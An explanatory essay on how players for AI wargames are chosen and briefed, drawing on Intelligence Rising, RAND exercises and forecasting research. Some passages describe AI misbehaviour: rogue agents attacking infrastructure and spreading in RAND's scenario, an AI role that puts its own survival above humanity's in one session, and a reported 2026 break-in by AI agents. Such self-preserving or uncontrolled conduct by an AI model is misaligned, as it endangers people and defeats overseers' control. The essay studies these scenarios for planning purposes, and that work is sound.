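# Choosing and Preparing the Players of AI Wargames

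## What is an AI wargame, and what do its players contribute?

An AI wargame is an exercise in which people play governments, companies or AI systems, make decisions in a scenario about advanced AI, and face the consequences of their own choices and everyone else's. "AI" refers to the subject of the game, and the players may use nothing more than cards and dice. In the 1820s two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, wrote rules for a *Kriegsspiel*, or war game, that represented tactical manoeuvres, and other armies soon copied them. Businesses, universities and emergency services now use wargames as well.

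### What makes it a game

The usual definition of a wargame comes from Peter Perla, for decades an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. In 1990 he defined it as a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual forces, and in which events affect and depend on the decisions of players on opposing sides. In his looser 2007 version, which the Naval Postgraduate School gives in its *Definitions*, events influence and follow from the decisions of "a human player or players". This version drops the opposing sides, so it also covers games with a lone player or a coalition whose members want different things. AI wargames need this broader definition because some of them seat every player in the same government.

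*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to the ways military games fail, repeats a line of Perla's: "Without human players there may be a model, but there is no game." Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that many people in the US Department of Defense nonetheless think wargames are computer combat simulations. In a computer simulation, the programmer has decided beforehand how each simulated actor responds, and an analyst can then run it thousands of times with different numbers. In a wargame, people make decisions during play, and the designer doesn't know in advance what they will decide.

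Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, justifies wargaming with a scale, borrowed from the analyst John Hanley, of how much is unknown about a problem. Engineering problems are at one end, followed by problems with calculable odds, such as the chance that a submarine is in a given patch of ocean, and then contests in which the free choices of several competitors determine the outcome. At the far end, nobody understands the problem well enough to write it down, perhaps because the decision-makers' beliefs and values are themselves unclear. A computer can work out where to look for the submarine, but it can't predict what China's leaders would do on hearing that an American company had built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks) unless the modeller has already put an answer in.

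Language models have blurred the distinction between wargames and simulations, because software can now improvise a role. IQT (In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies) built one such system, Snow Globe. It can play open-ended wargames by itself or assist human players, according to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. By Perla's definition, a run without human players is still a simulation.

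In a forecast survey, each respondent gives a date or a probability, and no answer changes the question that the next respondent sees. Wargame players react to one another, and their game produces a sequence of choices with reasons, from which no probability can be derived. The UK Ministry of Defence notes in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. Players make different choices even from the same starting position, so a single run shows only one of many possible outcomes.

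AI is worth gaming because the development of advanced AI meets three conditions that make a problem suited to role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) takes these conditions from the policy scholar Edward Parson. The outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several actors, nobody can list the actors' options in advance, and many complex organisations may have to work together.

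### One turn, step by step

Most AI wargames proceed in turns. One example is the structured version of Intelligence Rising, a game that Avin and colleagues describe. It has eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

Play starts with a scenario brief, which describes what has happened in the game world and what AI can do there. Each player also gets a role brief, which in this game is one sheet about the organisation and one about the character. Players talk first within their own team and soon with other teams, bargaining over data, money, staff and treaties. Each team then commits to a set of actions, some public and some private. For example, Alphabet might announce a safety agreement with Tencent and, in the same turn, start a secret research project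 that uses some of its limited stock of "talent". A chart of technologies shows which advances a company must make before it can attempt later ones.

Someone must then decide what these actions bring about, which wargamers call adjudication. For research, a team throws one die for each unit of talent, so Alphabet gets three throws for three units. The facilitator, who runs the game, decides nearly everything else, such as whether an act of espionage succeeds or a rival government believes a promise. The Ministry of Defence calls the use of dice rigid adjudication and the facilitator's judgement free adjudication. Some games mix the two by letting an umpire overrule the dice, and others leave the outcome to the collective opinion of players and umpires. The facilitator then announces the new state of the world, usually a year or two later in the game, and the next turn begins there. The game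 ends with a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals what the teams did in secret and the players can dispute the rulings.

The facilitator's beliefs therefore affect the result, as the players' do. Avin and colleagues concede that outcomes in their early free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", and the Ministry of Defence warns that an adjudicator can turn into a "dominant player". Readers of any game report should distinguish the players' influence from the facilitator's. For example, if a team steals a rival's AI model, its decision to try is evidence about the players, but its success is evidence about the facilitator or the dice.

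### Four exercises

A tabletop exercise is a short, discussion-based wargame led by a facilitator, usually lasting from two hours to a day. Most AI wargames are tabletop exercises, including the ones that supply much of the evidence about players.

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play that Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined in 2017. At first players picked their own roles and could attempt anything. From about 2019 the designers fixed the cast at two states and two technology companies and added the research rules. Sessions usually last four or five hours. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* quotes Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, on shorter sessions: "it just doesn't work." *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience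 of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The players in those games mostly came by choice or through their institutions.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, runs the "Day After AGI" exercises. Each takes two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players, whom RAND invites for their careers and knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports runs in which the players formed the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the scenario called Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack of unknown origin strikes vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players advise the president. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack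 and are spreading worldwide, before advising the president again.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the committee's first recommendation does not alter the news it gets in the second. By a strict reading of Perla this is a borderline case, since events shape the players' decisions far more than the reverse. The facilitator also has less to adjudicate, and the game produces little besides the players' discussion. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios within a year, and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the centre's total in the hundreds.

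The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise starts from the same assumptions but lets players reach other endings. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people and 30-minute rounds that each covered a few months. One person played the US president, another played the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. A dice roll set the AI's values, making it willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler acknowledges that a human player's plans are probably worse than anything a superintelligence would devise.

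The Stanford US-China crisis game is closer to an experiment. Teams of national-security experts advise the US president in a fictional confrontation over Taiwan that involves AI-enabled weapons. The researchers also give language models the same decisions, to see where their choices differ from the experts'.

### Who plays them in 2026

Policymakers, technologists and academics have all taken part in RAND's sessions. Leading AI laboratories and successive cohorts of AI doctoral students have played Intelligence Rising, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Intelligence officers have used Snow Globe games to try out AI assistants in their own work. Any group can ask the AI Futures Project to run its exercise, and the project has looked for a developer to build an online version in which language models would play the other roles. The eventual target is millions of players, according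 to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*.

AI companies also hold their own exercises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were privately gaming out a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed only that it conducts "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. These exercises may be wargames in Perla's sense or planning meetings, and Curi does not report who took part. That matters because a game about a revolt needs somebody to play the public and Congress, and an executive in either role would have to guess at the thinking of people who have just turned against the industry.

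### Teaching the players, or learning from them

In 1966 Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College distinguished two purposes of wargames, giving commanders experience in making decisions and giving them information for making decisions. McHugh thought a designer should choose one as the main purpose, though a game designed for either will also serve the other a little.

A teaching game succeeds if it changes its players, and a player who makes a serious mistake may benefit the most. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that games can change players because players, unlike readers and film audiences, are responsible for what happens, and so come away with something like experience. Their best example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. They also describe a game that the Federal Emergency Management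 Agency played in July 2004, which did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina. Organisers can at least check for an effect, as the Intelligence Rising team does by surveying players before and after the game.

An analytical game has to produce findings for people who were not there. Smith and colleagues wanted to know which issues the players struggled to make sense of, what capabilities they wished the government had, and what plans they wanted ready. Notetakers wrote down the discussion, and RAND's analysts compared the notes from four runs and published a list of seven key issues. One of them, how the public would respond to the crisis, is on the list because players in two of the four runs chose to talk about it. With other players in those two runs, the list might have had only six issues, and readers could not have told from it that one was missing.

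Most AI exercises try to serve both training and exploration. Avin and colleagues name these as the two purposes of their game. RAND presents its sessions as preparation for policymakers, while Girven writes that "each run adds data". But a mistake that helps the player learn can mislead the analyst. Rubel counts players' invalid decisions among the "artifacts" that corrupt a game's chain of cause and effect. An umpire reading a result from the wrong table is another such artifact, but Rubel considers invalid decisions harder to detect or avert. Players need not choose correctly, since somebody has to lose a contest, but Rubel asks that they not be "capricious or negligent". A player who misunderstands what the AI in the scenario can do may be neither, and the resulting decision will look sound in the notes.

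In an analytical game, the players are the measuring instrument, but there has been no real AGI crisis to check their judgments against. The next best thing is to know what they understood about AI, how closely they resembled the people they represented, how they came to be invited, and what the organisers told them before play began. These facts are as much a part of the method as the scenario and the rules.

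## What does a player need to know about AI?

Players can only choose actions that occur to them. They use their beliefs about what AI can do to compare those actions and to work out what the other teams are planning. This is a reason to choose players who are familiar with the technology.

### How a gap in knowledge becomes a move

Suppose a player is the minister for technology, and a company has reported that its newest model is breaking into other firms' computers. The minister can order the company to shut the model down, but the player doesn't know that a trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. The company probably keeps copies in several data centres, a business partner may host another, and a foreign intelligence service may have stolen one.

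So the minister doesn't think to ask where the copies are, or to have cloud providers search for them. The minister sees only two options, shutting the model down or leaving it on. Because shutting it down seems to end the danger, the minister is willing to do serious harm to achieve it, such as cutting off hospitals that have come to depend on the model. If a stolen copy is still running, cutting off the hospitals has achieved very little. In the next turn, the team playing China unveils a model of almost identical ability. Somebody who knew about weights would suspect theft, but the minister assumes it is a Chinese breakthrough and demands a crash programme to catch up, which China's players then react to.

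A player may order an immediate shutdown without considering that copies of the model could exist elsewhere. The notes will record that the government ordered the shutdown, and an analyst could easily take this as evidence that ministers would act firmly against a dangerous model, when the player misunderstood what a shutdown does. If the facilitator hasn't thought about copies either, the order will succeed in the game and nobody will notice the mistake.

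*Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) makes a similar point about planning in general, that people who miss or misunderstand key factors in a possible future see fewer ways of dealing with it. RAND's Robot Insurgency runs contain a mild example, mild because the players noticed what they didn't know. They wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attack reached it, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. In all four runs, they also asked whether the United States could shut down networked machines on a large scale.

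Smith and colleagues infer from such questions what the government needs to find out. That is reasonable when nobody knows the answer, as with the players' questions about what a rogue AI agent might want. But players can also ask a question because none of them knows something that a power company's engineer could easily have explained. Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing who the players were.

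### Which knowledge matters

Six kinds of knowledge affect the decisions that come up most often in AI wargames.

| What the player should understand | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the AI in the scenario can do without help, and how fast that is changing | Whether to wait a year for better evidence before regulating |
| Computing power: who makes and owns the chips, and how many it takes to train or run a model | Whether export controls, or a blockade of Taiwan, would slow a rival down |
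| Model weights: that a copy works as well as the original | Whether to order a shutdown, or let a company publish its model |
| Security: how hard it is to stop a capable state from stealing weights or research | Whether to protect a lead before extending it |
| Evaluation: that a test can reveal a dangerous ability, while a clean result doesn't prove there is none | Whether to accept a company's assurance that its model is safe |
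| Release: who in a company decides, and that staff may use a model long before the public sees it | When a regulator has to step in |

Of the things a player needs to know about, Intelligence Rising offers the clearest evidence for security. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed. It frequently blindsided teams late in the game, when they realised that their earlier successes might count for nothing because they hadn't secured their systems. One player, by contrast, knew more about computing power than the rules allowed for, and the designers added a mechanism for it at that player's request. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power became the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan.

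Expertise has been less help in predicting the pace of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters predicted AI progress. All the forecasts of AI capabilities that came due in 2024 or 2025 were too low. The game's designers also underestimated the pace. They made AI advance faster than their median estimates to jolt the players, and later found that the faster pace was closer to reality. A technical player may therefore predict the next year of AI progress no better than a diplomat, but with more confidence.

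None of the six requires the ability to write code or train a model. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí 2026), a review of tests of competent AI use, warns against putting such abilities on one scale. Somebody can know a great deal about AI and still trust its output too readily, and it is possible to supervise an AI agent safely without being able to explain the model's architecture. The warning also applies to engineers who play in wargames, since a person who trains models for a living may never have had to think about who has the authority to stop a release.

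A team can divide this knowledge among its members. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance whose organisers chose categories of experts by what each could contribute. They wanted security and defence experts for their knowledge of misuse, threats and adversaries' incentives, and brought in AI security analysts, biosecurity experts and specialists in terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. A wargame organiser could choose the members of each team in the same way. Some gaps are still likely in a game like Intelligence Rising, where teams usually have only two or three members. The member who knows about model weights also has to speak up before the team commits to its move.

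### Two different games with the same rules

Stephen Downes-Martin argued in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2009), his notes for a talk at the National Defense University, that a game about a new concept can produce two different kinds of finding. If the players are experts in the concept, the game explores how best to use it and where even experts would run into trouble. If they are novices, it explores how people who don't understand the concept would "flail around" with it, which shows what training they need. A sponsor may want either, but it is a problem if the sponsor pays for the expert game and gets the novice one without noticing.

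If a team of novices fails to contain a rogue AI model, their failure is evidence that officials like them need training, or at least a better plan, but it is little evidence that nobody could have contained the model. Whoever writes the report of the game might well draw the second conclusion anyway, because it's more dramatic and the notes are compatible with both.

Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, saw that novelty makes novice games more likely, because newer concepts have fewer experts and the average player knows less about them. Worse, he argued, many of the novices think they are experts. In a game called UC-04, a number of players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts. He concluded that anyone who claims such expertise in more than a few is either lying or "unskilled and unaware of it". Even one such claim made him suspect that the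 player's ability was roughly middling, because nobody has had time to become a world-class expert in something new.

AGI is an extreme case because nobody has been through an AGI crisis, although there are experts on chips, evaluations and the theft of model weights. An organiser can recruit for these established parts of the subject, but should be wary of people who claim to have mastered the rest.

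Downes-Martin suggests remedies at every stage of a game. The designer should include only a few novel concepts and play them repeatedly with the same core group. At registration, players should receive the documents on each concept, rate their own expertise and perhaps take an online test. When forming teams, the organiser should look for people with credible expertise in at least two of the concepts, since the sponsor usually wants to know how the concepts interact and a game is too short for one specialist to train another. The organiser should also spread experts across the teams according to the game's priorities. After the game, the analyst should qualify each team's moves by how much the team knew. For example, the analyst might report that the Chinese team decided to seize chip factories and that none of its members had ever worked on semiconductors.

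RAND, by contrast, runs its short exercises with many different audiences instead of repeating them with the same players. Smith and colleagues considered that breadth valuable because the implications of AGI are so uncertain. They probably collect more ideas this way, but most of their players face the situation for the first time. Repeated play also has a weakness when the subject is AGI, because no real events correct the players between sessions. By the fifth game, they may mainly have learned the facilitator's assumptions. Repeated play would work better for the parts of the subject where an outside specialist can correct them.

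### Do weak players really overrate themselves?

Downes-Martin based his claim about self-assessment on experiments that the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning published in 1999. In one, people took a logical reasoning test and estimated how they ranked. The bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a wrong answer takes the same skill as finding the right one, so people who lack the skill can't see their mistakes.

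Many later studies have reproduced the pattern, according to *Unskilled and unaware*, a 2024 article on how people judge their own judgments. Kruger and Dunning's explanation for it has held up less well. Part of any test score is luck, so the bottom quarter includes people who scored below their usual ability. Even if they judge that ability correctly, they will seem to overrate themselves. People of all abilities also tend to guess that they are somewhat above average, which is nearly right for strong performers but far too high for weak ones. Together these two effects can produce the pattern even if weak performers are not especially blind to their failings.

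*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 151 students and graduates. It measured skill with 48 visual puzzles and self-knowledge with a separate set of 90, so that bad luck on the skill test couldn't distort the measure of self-knowledge. After each of the 90 puzzles, participants rated how sure they were of their answer. The weak performers were less confident than the strong ones, as they should have been. The familiar pattern still appeared when people estimated their overall result, but it came overwhelmingly from differences in performance rather than in insight.

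Dunning has defended the Dunning-Kruger effect in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, arguing that self-insight can be measured in ways that avoid the statistical problem. His examples include a resuscitation class of 95 medical students, 36 of whom failed. The critics replied there that in a large online study Dunning also cites, differences in insight explained only a small fraction of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) still describes a debate about whether the effect exists.

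The direct evidence suggests that organisers of wargames can't use self-ratings to identify the players who understand AI. Verí pooled three studies in which a total of 2,765 people rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme, and at least two of them tested German-speaking adults from the general population. However, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced one of the tests, notes that research on other subjects has often found the same weak relationship.

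*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found low correlations among 288 Taiwanese teachers. Some groups of teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so an organiser who only discounts those who boast, as Downes-Martin's rule suggests, could still overlook a modest expert. The correlation may well be higher among AI wargame players, because their knowledge varies much more. A researcher who trains models surely knows more about them than a career diplomat, and both are aware of it. Self-ratings are probably least useful for ranking the many players in between.

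So Downes-Martin's advice to test players is sounder than the psychology behind it, but existing tests are unsuitable. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions is about which classroom task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. A player could answer correctly without knowing that anyone can steal a model. Verí also reports that a 12-question version of one test gives a usable total but unreliable scores for separate topics, and an organiser needs the topic scores to find out, for example, that nobody on the American team understands chips. Organisers would do better to write a few questions about the scenario, such as who could still run the model after the company deletes its own copy. Players could also rate their confidence in each answer, since the weak performers in McIntosh and colleagues' experiment were less sure of theirs.

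### What the facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed

Most of the published observations of how background knowledge affects an AI wargame come from Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players from technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. This is consistent with people choosing from the actions they can think of. How roles are assigned can therefore affect the result. If all the engineers play the companies and all the policy people play the governments, the companies will probably advance the technology quickly while the governments struggle to understand it.

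Government teams often failed to devise inventive or effective regulation, and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some members were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating large parts of the economy or approaching the most powerful AI in the game. The facilitators conclude that real governments should bring in outside experts early.

That conclusion may be right, but the design of the game makes it hard to draw from these results. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. In the version that set this pattern, each team had only two policy actions per turn, so even a well-informed government team could have fallen behind. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree", a menu of options that reflects research on how to govern advanced AI. If government teams do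 much better with it than without it, a lack of ideas was holding them back. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the policy tree out of their analysis, so this comparison still needs to be made.

Between 2020 and 2024 the facilitators also noticed that players arrived knowing more about AI risk. In their experience, this knowledge tends to focus a game on "the thornier aspects of race dynamics and coordination challenges". For example, players who already accept that an unsafe model could be catastrophic can spend their time on how the United States and China would verify a treaty. The observation is plausible, but it comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who did not measure what players knew and had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The release of ChatGPT in the middle of the period and the facilitators' own growing experience could also have changed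 the games.

Knowing about a danger didn't make players avoid it. Many came from backgrounds where AI safety is a familiar concern, and in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team ever did so because of imminent safety concerns. The players may have thought that their rivals would deploy anyway, or that a real company would go ahead. Technical knowledge helps players understand their options but doesn't determine which one they choose.

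### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

When Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency in 2025, they treated uncontrolled AI agents as a hypothetical danger and wrote that it was unclear what a loss of control might look like. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. Also in July, RAND (2026) warned that damaging AI incidents "may become a persistent feature of the environment".

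In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players preferred military preparations in places such as the Taiwan Strait if they suspected China of the cyberattack, but rapid cooperation with China if they suspected a rogue AI agent. A player who remembers July 2026 has good reason to suspect an AI agent earlier. The same scenario with the same rules could therefore produce a different recommendation now, and a reader comparing an older run with a new one might wrongly attribute the difference to the players' politics or seniority.

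Some knowledge about AI lasts longer than the rest. A copy of a model's weights will still work as well as the original next year, but a player's idea of what models can do, or which companies matter, may be wrong within months. The game Intelligence Rising was built around big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but by 2024 its designers acknowledged that small startups were producing the best AI systems. Its players' concerns changed too. In the opening turns, especially before ChatGPT, they tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms.

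Organisers value former officials for their experience of government, but someone who left office in 2023 may know how a crisis meeting works and still have an outdated picture of AI. A report should therefore give the date of each run and, ideally, when the players last worked on AI. A briefing can fill some of the gaps in their knowledge, but it can also lead players to adopt the organiser's views.

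### Would ignorant players be more realistic?

Most presidents and ministers are not AI experts. If a game is meant to show how they would behave, a team of experts may make them look more competent than they are. A real minister might well order an AI shut down and forget about its copies, and a game with only expert players would not reveal that risk.

Downes-Martin's notes contain some support for this. He calls American players' interpretation of an enemy's moves "valid (not necessarily correct...)", because people from the same culture would make the real decisions. By the same logic, a mistake about AI is a valid result if the real decision-makers would make it too. Smith and colleagues had a related reason for mixing policymakers with and without technical expertise: a similar mixture might make policy in a real crisis.

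A player's ignorance has to resemble that of the leader they are playing. A graduate student and a head of government may both know nothing about model weights and still have quite different misconceptions, the student's from online forums and the leader's from conversations with chief executives. How much a player should know also depends on the role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that expert players made their games more realistic, and at least 39 of the 43 games included at least one expert. This is convincing for the company teams, since the head of research at an AI company is an expert by definition, but much less convincing for the person playing the president.

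Presidents also have advisers. RAND represents them by having a subject-matter expert brief the players and answer their questions, and by giving the players courses of action prepared by their fictional staff. Without such help, an uninformed player is worse off than an uninformed president. Even with advice, a leader has to ask the right question and may have to choose between a government scientist and a company that disagree. A realistic game should include these situations, and it can do so only if somebody in the room knows enough to give the advice.

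How much players should know about AI depends on what the organiser wants to find out. In a teaching game such as de Nooijer and Stolk's *REAIM War Game*, which aims to show students what AI can and cannot do in the military domain, players can start out knowing little. A game about how a particular government would react needs players who know about as much as its leaders, with advisers as good as theirs. A game meant to find the best available response needs the most knowledgeable players possible, even though no cabinet would know as much. An organiser with the budget for several runs could play the same scenario with well-informed ministers, with uninformed ministers who have an adviser, and with uninformed ministers on their own. If enough groups played each version, comparing the results would show how much harm the ignorance does and how much of it an adviser can prevent.

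## Can players act as officials, executives or foreign leaders they have never been?

A player can understand AI very well and still have little idea what a president is allowed to do about it. Every office has its own legal powers and budget, rivals inside the same institution, and people whose agreement the holder needs. The holder also wants something from the job, such as another term or a rising share price. Someone who has held the office already knows all this, but a stand-in has to learn it from the role brief, the other players or the news.

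### Nationalising an AI company

In the third turn of an imaginary game, an American company is about to finish building AGI, and the player acting as US president announces that the government is nationalising the company. The facilitator accepts this to keep the game moving. By the next turn, the company's researchers are working for the Pentagon, and the Chinese team has begun to mobilise its own companies in response.

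A real president would have a much harder time taking over an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A leading AI company could cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and only Congress can appropriate the money. Members of the president's own party may balk at the price. The defence secretary may badly want the company, while the commerce secretary would rather regulate it. The company's researchers can also resign, even if the takeover succeeds.

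The same player is also likely to overlook some of a president's powers. The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew every few years, lets the government require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of advanced chips. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into shares. A former White House lawyer might combine enough of these measures to get much of what the player wanted from nationalisation, without asking Congress for a new law.

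The notes of this game show that the president took over a company and China escalated in response. China's escalation may be informative, since the Chinese team did have to respond to a seizure, but the takeover itself is poor evidence about how presidents act. The facilitator could have asked the player which law the order relied on, but would have needed to know some law to judge the answer.

Knowledge of an office can also make a player too timid. Truman did seize the mills, and the courts took weeks to stop him. In a race to AGI, a few weeks of control might be enough, and a lawyer who dismissed the idea as illegal would miss that possibility. Avin and colleagues tried to guard against both errors in their early, free-form games. They told players to pursue the role's goals within real-world constraints, but added a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be one the player considered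 only 10% likely. The rule makes sense because governments occasionally surprise everyone, and a game in which each player always did the most likely thing would be too uneventful. But it relies on the player's sense of what is likely, which someone who has never worked in a government may lack.

### Westerners playing China

Most players in the Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed were Western and were more comfortable playing Western actors, but their confidence did not clearly track their accuracy. American players, for instance, were bad at switching between presidents of different parties, even though they had presumably followed American politics for most of their lives. A minister in Beijing can't have been easier for them to play accurately. The facilitators could only judge accuracy by impression, because they had no real decisions to compare with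 the players' choices.

The Chinese government and the Chinese technology company often acted as one. This has some basis, since the Communist Party can make a company do things that an American president can't. But the two have different interests. In 2021 Chinese regulators stopped approving new video games for about eight months, which hurt Tencent, one of the world's largest games publishers. Tencent represents Chinese industry in the structured version of Intelligence Rising. If its players just carry out Beijing's wishes, the company will never hide a breakthrough from the Party or lobby against a treaty. The American president still has to argue with Alphabet, so China looks more united than the United States, perhaps only because nobody in the room knew what Tencent's managers and Party officials disagree about.

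Players in different groups also repeatedly portrayed China as careful about AI safety. If most of them had read the same articles about Beijing's rules for chatbots and the Party's dislike of anything it can't control, the groups didn't reach this view independently. Forty groups that share a belief for this reason provide little more evidence about China than one group does.

The rules of a game could also explain the China players' caution. If China starts behind, its players gain from any agreement that slows everybody down, as would the players of any other country in that position. Or players who worried about AI safety may have attributed their own worries to a leader whose thinking they couldn't imagine. That would be mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign actor reasons as you do. Stereotyping is the opposite mistake, because it makes the foreigner too different, but both can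 lead players to make the same cautious move recorded in the notes.

An organiser could distinguish between these explanations fairly cheaply by running two other versions of the game. The first would call the countries A and B but keep their starting positions. If the players in China's position were still cautious, that position would probably be the reason. The second would give the Chinese roles to people who have worked in Chinese ministries or technology companies. Until somebody tries this, China's caution in Intelligence Rising is better evidence of what Western players believe than of what China would do.

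### Two doubts about predicting decisions

Downes-Martin, who warned about novices who take themselves for experts, also had two doubts about playing roles. The first is that people can't predict even their own decisions. He took this from Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote about the failure of American intelligence over Iraq. According to Jervis, even an introspective person with a good reason to get it right can't estimate how he would have behaved with different information.

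Yet wargame players have to do something very similar when they imagine that it is some future year and an AI has escaped, and then decide what to do. If Downes-Martin is right, even a serving national security adviser who plays the national security adviser is an unreliable guide to what they would do in the real crisis. He thought nobody could assume this problem away when players had no experience of the situation, such as a nuclear war or a major war with China. The same applies to an AGI crisis, which no player has experienced.

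His remedy is to study the players' reasoning more than their decisions. Players should record how they interpreted the information and which options they consciously rejected, and the organiser should vary the information to see what changes. In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, for example, the players' advice changed with whom they suspected of the attack. A real committee might give different advice, but the finding is still useful because the government can work on identifying attackers now.

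The second doubt is that if people can't predict their own behaviour, they will be even worse at predicting other people's, especially that of leaders from another culture. Military wargamers call their own side Blue and the opponent Red, and Downes-Martin thought too few people could really think like Red. Emigrants may have political agendas, and many know little about how their old government makes decisions. Similarly, he suggested, an American with a grudge against Washington isn't necessarily an authority on its political and military decisions. Americans who know the foreign culture well and can get a security clearance are rare, and the organiser has to trust that they understand it correctly.

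So he advised organisers to choose questions that don't require players to portray Red faithfully. Mirror-imaging does no harm if the game is about how Blue copes with what Red can do, because Red's players can then ignore national habits and be as dangerous as Red's capabilities permit. Americans can play the thieves in a game about whether an American company could protect its model weights from determined theft. They can't stand in for China in a game about whether it would honour a treaty on AI, because the answer depends on China's intentions.

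Where intentions do matter, Downes-Martin would trust only one comparison, in which the analyst records what Red meant by its moves and what Blue thought Red meant. Blue's interpretation is useful because its players come from the right culture, but Red's interpretation of Blue is suspect unless Red's players come from the culture they represent. Even the comparison he trusts needs care, because two groups of Americans probably understand each other better than the US government understands China's. If an American Blue badly misreads an American Red, the real misunderstanding could well be worse.

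### Students who did better than the experts

Experiments by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School are more hopeful. They tested whether role-play could reproduce the outcomes of real disputes. The researchers wrote descriptions of past conflicts, usually with the names disguised, and listed possible outcomes for each. Some participants read the description and picked the outcome they thought most likely. Others each received one role, met the other parties in character, and negotiated for up to about an hour. The researchers counted the decision each group reached as its forecast.

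Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared the two approaches on six conflicts and added a third group, experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The role-playing groups, mostly students, were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, and people using unaided judgement 28%. Choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time. Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit the game theorists better, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six, in which the opposing parties never met. The table gives the share of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

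| Conflict | Random choice | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Students playing the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
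| A steel company's managers decide whether to build new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

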